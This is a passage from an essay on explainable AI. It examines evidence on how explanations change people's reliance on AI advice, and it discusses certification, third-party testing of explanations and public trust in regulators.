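These warnings rest on argument and a few examples, and Chung and colleagues did not measure how often regulators or companies are falsely reassured. Courts have since gone some way towards requiring true explanations. Still, a simple calculation shows how an explanation could be worse than none. Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 models, of which 20 are faulty, and has time to inspect 20. If it chooses at random, it should find four faulty models. Now suppose it inspects only models with worrying explanations. Suppose also that providers with something to hide work harder on their explanations, so 90% of faulty models have reassuring ones,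 compared with 70% of sound models. That leaves two faulty models and 24 sound ones with worrying explanations, so 20 inspections should find about 1.5 faulty models.

If providers were honest and their explanations mostly faithful, the percentages might be reversed, and the explanations would help the supervisor choose. The supervisor can't know which situation it is in without testing a sample of the explanations.

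### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts certify AI systems instead of explaining them to users. Panels of specialists would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, document its performance under controlled conditions, and record its accuracy in different settings. Other experts could challenge the results. Users would then rely on certified systems much as patients rely on prescribed drugs without knowing how they work.

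They argue on logical grounds that post hoc explanation is self-defeating. If a simpler model represents the original completely and faithfully, the original was never opaque and needed no separate explanation. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end.

The second half of this argument is unconvincing, because people can measure how well an explanation matches a model without explaining the match. The linear formula for the invented lender gets all four scores wrong but all four decisions right. Anyone can establish this by running the model four times, without a third model. An incomplete explanation can still be good evidence for the claims that someone has tested.

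A clear advantage of certification is that patients and loan applicants don't have to become experts. It would work well for a diagnosis that a doctor can confirm with another test. It is less suitable for a loan refusal, because no expert can look up whether the applicant would have repaid. Certifiers could also make the same mistake as the first hospital in the X-ray example, where the model was right about 88% of patients. To decide where a certificate is valid, they need to know which conditions the model depends on, and someone has to test any claim about those conditions. Afroogh and colleagues' proposal allows for such testing, since they want developers to keep studying how models work. Under their proposal, many explanations would go to experts instead of users, but the explanations would still need to be tested.

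### The revised argument

The argument survives these objections in a narrower form.

1. Validation comes first, but some decisions in governing high-stakes AI also require explanations.
2. When people use an explanation to settle a question about a system, it serves as evidence.
3. An explanation is evidence only to the extent that people would have been less likely to receive it if it were false.
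4. Many explanations now reach people who cannot test them, and nobody independent has tested them on those people's behalf.

Untested explanations should therefore not settle important questions about a system unless there is some other good reason to believe them. A bank's developers can still use one to look for bugs, but the bank's supervisor should not close a discrimination inquiry because of one. This doesn't require every applicant to be able to run the lender's model. Whether untested explanations do more harm than good depends largely on how people respond to them, and experiments are needed to find that out.

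## How explanations change people's reliance on AI advice

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 58.8% had wanted their explanations to enhance trust. This is a sensible aim only if the system deserves more trust than it gets. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", and gives the example of people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They trusted him too much, and would have been better off with a way to tell that he did not deserve it.

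### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in relation to a particular task. A loan officer *trusts* a model to judge borrowers accurately if the officer believes that it can and accepts the risk that it might not. The model is *trustworthy* for this task if it can in fact judge borrowers accurately. The officer can therefore be mistaken in trusting or distrusting it.

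*Reliance* is behavior, such as accepting a model's recommendation. It doesn't always show trust, since a loan officer may follow the model's advice only because the bank insists. O'Neill similarly argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of trust or mistrust.

*Warranted trust* rests on evidence that a system deserves it, and would change if that evidence changed. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. The user may be right about the model, because a developer with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would be just as strong if the model got worse. Researchers could test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it before and after making the model better or worse. The more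 trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

### When an explanation only persuades

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer accepts 70% of the recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. A persuasive explanation raises this to 85% for both kinds. A helpful explanation would instead raise acceptance of right advice, say to 90%, and lower acceptance of wrong advice, say to 30%. (All these numbers are invented.)

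| | Right advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 | 17 | 71 |
| Helpful explanation | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The last column counts the officer's right decisions, which are accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. With the persuasive explanation, the officer accepts 17 errors instead of 14 and is no better at telling good advice from bad. Right decisions still rise from 62 to 71, because the officer accepts more advice and the model is usually right. The officer could reach 80 by accepting everything without reading it. If the model were right in only 40 cases, the same explanation would reduce right decisions from 46 to 43.

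Only the helpful explanation lets the officer do better than the model alone. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They call accepting wrong output *overreliance*, a term that *Show me the evidence* (2026) also applies to inappropriately leaving a decision to an AI system. Researchers can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a persuasive one by overall accuracy alone, so they also need to report how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

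### The early experiments

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when AI advice came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI system in these studies was more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, while the AI system alone reached 87.0%. People who had the system's advice and explanations reached 74.6%, so they would have done better if they had always followed the system's advice.

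Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as most influential.

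On the beer reviews, the system alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding the standard explanation did not improve on that (88%). On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the law questions, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones.

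The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the system's mistakes were on reviews that people usually judged correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore noticed the errors and learned to rely on the system less.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found similar problems when they showed people the model itself instead of an approximation like LIME's. This suggests that unfaithful explanations are not the only cause. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight features.

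In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it overpriced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, probably because the extra information distracted them. This disadvantage almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. People who saw a formula also corrected these mistakes better when they had to make their own estimate before seeing the model. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful and help people predict a model without helping them notice its mistakes.

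Even poor explanations can raise trust. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust a system more, including one in which the explanation's quality made no difference. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, although they partly understood the mathematics of the models.

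Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

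Explanations don't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained many errors.

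### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

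*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analyzes accuracy instead, across 27 articles. It expresses each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's results vary.

| Comparison | Average effect | Share of the comparison group that the average person with explained advice would beat |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | About 70% |
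| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 | About 54% |

The percentages in the last column assume that results follow a bell curve, and an explanation with no effect would give 50%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the advice itself. Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies most at risk of bias and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in the most reliable ones. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly. The small average could also result from larger effects that cancel out, which Bansal and colleagues found when they separated the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong.

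Results with clinicians look more favourable. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it. Some of these improvements may come from the AI advice rather than the explanations. In one study of neurosurgical diagnosis, for example, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Clinicians do sometimes notice bad explanations. In another study, they trusted a system less because its explanations located the relevant areas poorly.

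Language models can support their advice with citations, which seem easier to check than heatmaps. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. Citations had a less encouraging effect.

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
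| Physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians who had been right gave in to wrong advice | 8% | 65% |

When answers included citations, people's acceptance of right advice was 43 percentage points higher, but their acceptance of wrong advice was 57 points higher. This resembles the persuasive explanation in the loan example, where accuracy improves overall while people accept more errors. The citations may not account for the whole difference, because the answers that included them may also have been more convincing in other ways.

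Physicians can also trust a system too little. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic system with a reasoning model. Physicians overrelied on the two at similar rates, 23.9% for the agentic system and 27.4% for the reasoning model. But they distrusted correct outputs at a rate of 4.6% for the agentic system and 52.9% for the reasoning model. The two systems differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their explanations.

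Showing people an AI system's confidence may help them more than a written explanation. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice, but textual explanations did not. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their system's confidence figures before the experiment because they matched its real accuracy poorly.

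### Explanations that let people verify the advice

Fok and Weld argue that explanations so often fail because they improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system states that there is a way through, and the user must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system draws its route, the user can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists.

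An explanation like this can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies half of a set of images correctly and an AI system that classifies only a tenth correctly. If the explanations always reveal whether the system is right, the person can accept its correct answers and work out the rest alone. The expected accuracy is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%,

which is better than either could achieve separately.

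The usual explanations in XAI studies don't let users check the AI's answer without doing the task themselves. In one example, a system wrongly classifies a negative film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is positive, but the user must read the whole review to discover that the writer hated the film. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can be enough to check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born.

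Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three cases people did equally well when they saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld developed their theory from studies whose results were already available, and they had to judge which explanations allowed verification. Five successes on tasks such as mazes and trivia questions are also little evidence for a general rule. A new experiment that confirmed their predictions would be more convincing. For a maze with three exits, where the user must find the nearest, they predict that drawing the shortest route to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, because the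 user can't compare it with the others, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three will.

A doctor can use a citation to verify advice only by reading the source and judging whether it supports the claim. A doctor who is short of time may treat the citation itself as a sign of quality. Some researchers therefore use *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Fok and Weld warn that this takes time and effort, and expect it to work better with explanations that are easy to verify.

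### Checking the advice and checking the explanation

Verifying a recommendation is different from testing an explanation of the model. Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and its explanation is that it relied on a shadow in the left lung. Confirming that the patient has pneumonia doesn't establish that the model relied on the shadow.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
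|---|---|---|
| A doctor examines the shadow | Whether the X-ray supports the diagnosis | Whether the model used the shadow |
| A developer removes the shadow from the image and reruns the model | Whether the output depends on the shadow | Whether the patient has pneumonia |

Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters much less than its verifiability. An unfaithful explanation still helps the patient if it leads the doctor to a real sign of pneumonia. A faithful explanation, such as the apartment-price formula, may not help at all.

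But in many high-stakes decisions, people can't verify the AI's advice when they have to decide. A loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld acknowledge this, and they also criticise the usual practice of judging reliance by how each case turns out. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. By the usual standard, the officer was right to accept the advice for one and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the officer followed the advice when the model could be expected to do better than the officer.

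A tested explanation could help with that judgement. The pneumonia model had learned to recognise images from a portable X-ray machine rather than signs of pneumonia, and it failed at the hospital where staff used that machine for everyone. A doctor there who knew this would have good reason to ignore the model's advice, even without being able to verify a particular patient's diagnosis. In this case the explanation's faithfulness would matter a great deal, because the doctor would be relying on it to describe the model correctly.

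### Telling people the test result

The apartment experiments come close to varying testability, because only participants who saw the formula could check by arithmetic how the model had reached a price. But neither Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues told participants whether an explanation had passed a test. Haag could not analyse whether more valid explanations worked better, because most studies did not report the necessary measures or were too similar to compare. The results so far therefore concern people's response to explanations in general, and may not apply to explanations that come with a test result.

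Researchers could test this with the X-ray model by randomly assigning doctors to three groups that all receive the same advice and explanations. The first group sees nothing else. The second also sees a true test result for each explanation, such as "removing this shadow did not change the output". The third also sees an official-looking badge that contains no test result.

If doctors use the test results well, those who learn that an explanation failed should examine the X-ray more carefully and accept fewer wrong diagnoses than doctors who see only the explanation, without rejecting more right ones. If the empty badge raises acceptance as much as a passed test does, the doctors are probably responding to the appearance of testing. Researchers could also replace the model with a worse one partway through, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest, to see whether the doctors' trust falls when the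 test results get worse.

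## From tested explanations to public trust

Most people will never test an explanation of an AI system. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey, completed in January 2025, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds of them used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that about half of respondents felt they did not understand AI or when and how it is used.

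Testing could still matter to these people if a competent body tested explanations for them, published the results and penalised failures. People would then need to learn enough about this to trust some systems more and others less. No study seems to have examined this whole process for explanations of AI, so it remains a proposal. There is evidence, however, about what people want from explanations, whom they would trust to check AI, and how they respond to certificates.

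### Explanation or accuracy

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents. Of these, 62% thought an AI system's decision should always come with an explanation, including the 37% who thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation.

Two earlier citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, gave a more varied answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 36 jurors heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days, then chose between three systems in each of four situations. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as the expert and explained its decisions partly. System C was more accurate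 than the expert but explained almost nothing.

| Situation | Votes for A (full explanation) | Votes for B | Votes for C (highest accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could learn from a decision and find bias in the system.

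The survey asked about AI decisions in general, which may be why its respondents seemed to care so little about accuracy. The jurors had specific cases and much more time, but there were only 36 of them, and the organisers had set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. In practice, choosing between accuracy and explanation isn't always necessary, since a readable model can sometimes be as accurate as an opaque one. Neither the survey question nor the three systems distinguished true explanations from false ones. Someone who wants an explanation in a criminal case presumably wants a true one, but these results don't show how much accuracy they would give up for it.

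Outside medicine, people may also care a lot about accuracy. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants had to trade accuracy against fairness. For decisions about prison, mortgages and insurance, they significantly preferred a system with high bias and no inaccuracy. For jobs, no option was a clear favourite. The study did not ask about explanations, and few real systems could offer perfect accuracy.

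The best recent evidence on hiring comes from *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). The researchers showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
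|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| It gives a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| It has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The audit is the feature most like third-party testing, and it had the smallest effect. But participants learned only whether an audit was available, not what it had found or what would happen if the system failed. A bias audit also compares groups and doesn't help an individual applicant reverse a rejection.

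Wang and colleagues also found that applicants did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes. The effect of an appeal changed by less than three percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates. The researchers had expected it to rise with the error rate if applicants valued appeals only as a way to correct mistakes. Applicants may see an appeal as a sign of respect, or they may doubt that appeals work well in a bad system. Either way, a published test result is unlikely to satisfy people who want to challenge a decision about themselves. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the appeals required no time or effort from applicants.

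Public preferences cannot replace testing. Some participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) preferred explanations that seemed more plausible to them, possibly because of what they already believed. A lender that chose explanations by popularity could give applicants reasons that appeal to them but had no effect on the model's output.

### Whom people trust to check AI

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing it (they could choose more than one). People over 55 preferred regulators, while those aged 18 to 44 preferred companies. But 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, can stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm.

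The institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% considered independent regulation important, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Parker works for the institute and argues for stricter regulation, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that products should be safe before anyone sells them. The poll is good evidence that people want independent checks, but it doesn't show that such checks would make them trust AI more.

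The government would probably have to create the testing body, but 84% of respondents in the same poll were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that only 40% of respondents in a Nesta survey of more than 2,000 UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. People who distrust the government may not believe a body it appoints, however good the tests are.

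### What a published result could tell people

Suppose that 80 of 100 lenders give applicants the true reasons for refusals and 20 give false ones. An independent body tests them all. It passes 95% of the lenders that give true reasons and, by mistake, 10% of those that give false ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Lenders giving true reasons | Lenders giving false reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
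| Pass | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Fail | 4 | 18 | 22 |

An applicant who knows only the overall figures should be 80% confident in any lender's reasons before the results come out. Afterwards, the applicant should be 76/78, or about 97%, confident in a lender that passed and 4/22, or about 18%, confident in one that failed. The applicant can make this adjustment without knowing what a SHAP value is.

Few people will look up test results for an AI system they have never heard of. Only 24% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan, and only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Experts interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, liked the idea of labels from an unbiased third party but worried that technical measures might overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

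Penalties could partly make up for this. If the regulator stops the 22 failing lenders from using their models until they have fixed the explanations, an applicant who has never heard of the test will meet only lenders that passed. The applicant would then be trusting the regulator, and that trust would be warranted only if people would find out, and trust it less, if it stopped doing its job. Journalists, courts and consumer groups could watch the regulator for the public, but they would need evidence of how well its oversight works. An Ada Lovelace Institute report, *Measuring Up*, warns that the UK government still lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works, according to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

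### Certificates, proofs and results

The results of the most direct experiment on the final step are not very encouraging. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had an AI adviser with no quality checks. A second had one certified by TÜV, an inspection organisation known in Germany for testing cars. A third had one with a mathematical proof guaranteeing that it worked correctly, and the last had a certified human adviser.

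| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI without checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified AI | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were too small to distinguish from chance. However, people with the verified adviser felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked than people with the unchecked one did.

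Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This news affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof did. People understandably judge an adviser by results, but this can mislead them because a good adviser may lose money in a bad market.

The experiment may underestimate how much certificates can affect trust. Participants were warned that certification did not ensure that the certified adviser functioned correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that the verified adviser used appropriate processes. Those who took these warnings seriously had good reason not to trust the advisers more. No participant saw an adviser that had failed a check, and a failure might affect trust more than a pass. The experiment also tested assurance about the adviser rather than about its explanations.

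### What medicines have that explanations lack

When people take medicines, they already rely on tests they can't run themselves. Patients rarely read clinical trials, but regulators do, and a company can't normally sell a new drug without their approval. Trust in medicines also comes from doctors and from the experience of getting better. But four features of the system give patients good reason for their trust, and explanations of AI mostly lack them.

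| | Medicines | Explanations of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures | Trials compare outcomes such as deaths or strokes, usually with the main outcome chosen beforehand | Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and different tests can rank methods differently |
| Access | Companies must give regulators their trial data, and inspectors can visit trial sites and factories | An outside tester often depends on the provider for access to the model |
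| Incident reporting | Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects | People rarely discover that an explanation was false |
| Sanctions | Regulators can refuse, suspend or withdraw approval | Few rules set a penalty for failing a test of an explanation |

These features developed partly in response to disasters. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 to collect reports of side effects. Monitoring has to continue after approval because approval doesn't catch every danger. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, because a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

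The lack of incident reporting may be the hardest gap to fix. A patient can report a rash without knowing its cause, but an applicant who receives a false reason for a refusal does not notice that it is false. A reporting scheme would therefore miss most false explanations, and the testing body would have to look for them by regularly rerunning a random sample of decisions.

It may be easier to agree on measures for narrow claims, such as whether a higher income would have changed a decision. A regulator could start with these claims, much as drug regulators approve a drug for a particular disease rather than for health in general.

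### Trust as an aim of the AI Act

One purpose of the EU's AI Act is to promote the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, but the Act never defines trust or trustworthiness. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* traces how the European Commission came to use these words. In 2018, the Commission wrote that safety and effective compensation for victims help build users' trust. A year later, its expert group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. In 2020, the Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI.

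The aim of making AI deserve trust can conflict with the aim of getting people to use it. If published tests showed that many lenders gave false reasons and applicants then avoided those lenders, the tests would serve the first aim but set back the second. The Act's drafters seem to have assumed that people will adopt AI once it deserves their trust, but the experiment with the investment adviser suggests that people may not notice when it does.

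Langenbucher finds a more specific role for explanations in the Act, which is to help people enforce their rights. Someone who wants to sue over a credit score needs to know what led to it and who was responsible. On this view, people can trust a system partly because they can get a remedy when it goes wrong. A false explanation undermines this, because it may lead someone to sue on the wrong grounds or not at all. Langenbucher also stresses that a person can understand a decision and still consider it unfair or unlawful.

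Courts may have to examine a credit agency's trade secrets, but Langenbucher doubts that they have the technical expertise to detect manipulated counterfactuals. Langenbucher suggests that independent experts or a neutral intermediary may have to check the counterfactuals.

### An intermediary for credit scores

*Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, including Langenbucher, 2025) describes how such an intermediary could work. A lender or credit agency would deposit its model, training data and documentation with a trusted body, which would keep them in a secure facility. Applicants could ask this body, instead of the lender, to explain a decision, and it would send them a plain-language report without revealing the model.

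An applicant's report might combine SHAP values with counterfactuals. It could state that low income and past missed payments led to a refusal, and that an extra $1,000 in savings would probably have changed the result. It would also warn the applicant that this explanation did not come directly from the model. Supervisors would get a report on the whole model, including its performance for different demographic groups.

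The proposal addresses a practical problem in Germany, where only civil courts can enforce the right to an explanation. These courts can order the parties to keep a trade secret from outsiders, but they can't examine it without showing it to the person suing. Bauer and colleagues report that the credit agency SCHUFA has responded by using only relatively simple models and disclosing full details only to data protection authorities.

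An intermediary would remove the lender's freedom to choose the most flattering explanation and have all the access it needs for testing, but its explanations would not automatically be true. SHAP values leave important questions open no matter who calculates them. Bauer and colleagues want human experts to ensure that reports are meaningful and not misleading, but they don't specify a test that a report could fail. They would judge pilot projects by how quickly reports arrive, how many disputes they resolve, how often they uncover rule breaches and how satisfied users are. Measuring user satisfaction could even favor plausible but false explanations. A better pilot would also rerun the model for every counterfactual and publish the share that were wrong.

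The scheme also faces legal obstacles. EU law lets organisations use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for, so a lender might not be allowed to use its training data to produce explanations. If the intermediary merely processed data for the lender, it would have to follow the lender's instructions and could not be independent. If it shared legal responsibility for the data, it would take on many more duties. The lender would still have to provide its own explanation, and an applicant could use any difference between the two to claim damages. That risk would give lenders a strong reason to check their explanations, but also a reason to oppose the scheme.

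### Who pays the tester

Bauer and colleagues would consider either a public agency or a business as the intermediary. A public agency could have the legal power to demand information, but it might be slow and lack experts. A business might be quicker, but it would have an interest in pleasing lenders if they paid for its reports. Bauer and colleagues suggest regulatory oversight, audit standards and regular rotation as safeguards.

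In the earlier example of 100 lenders, suppose the tester becomes lenient and passes 60% of the lenders that give false reasons, instead of 10%. Now 76 lenders with true reasons and 12 with false ones pass, so an applicant should be only 86% confident that a lender that passed gives true reasons. That is hardly better than the 80% they started with, but the certificate looks the same. Public funding doesn't rule out this problem, since officials may also want to protect an industry. A second body could retest a random sample of the lenders that passed and publish how many should have failed.

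Drug companies' fees fund much of medicines regulators' work, so industry funding doesn't by itself make testing worthless. But the regulators have legal powers and agreed measures, and other scientists can often examine the published trials. A private intermediary for explanations would start without most of these protections.

### When trust ought to fall

Some governments and campaigners treat low trust as an obstacle to the use of AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* recommends building "justified trust". The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes a strategy in which the government would ensure that AI is robustly tested and proportionately regulated, and would run a national communication programme to improve public attitudes. The communication programme could increase trust even if the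 testing and regulation failed, in which case people would have no better reason to trust AI than before.

Publishing test failures might well lower trust. If people had assumed that 95% of lenders gave true reasons and tests showed that only 80% did, their average trust in lenders ought to fall. This is an objection to testing only if the aim is to raise trust regardless of the facts.

A more serious worry is that people will draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. A cancer detection system might find tumours very accurately and still produce unfaithful heatmaps. If patients heard only that it had "failed a test", some might refuse a scan that could save their lives. Most of the jurors in 2019 would have accepted an accurate medical system with almost no explanation. The testing body should therefore publish a system's accuracy separately from the faithfulness of its explanations, and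 a hospital could remove the heatmaps but keep the system.

Some people also have good reason to trust a system less than others do. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Earlier research found that facial recognition classified white men more accurately than darker-skinned women. People whom a system is more likely to misidentify are right to trust it less, and an average accuracy figure for the whole population would hide their higher risk. Explanations could also be less accurate for some groups, so testers should report how often explanations are wrong for each group.
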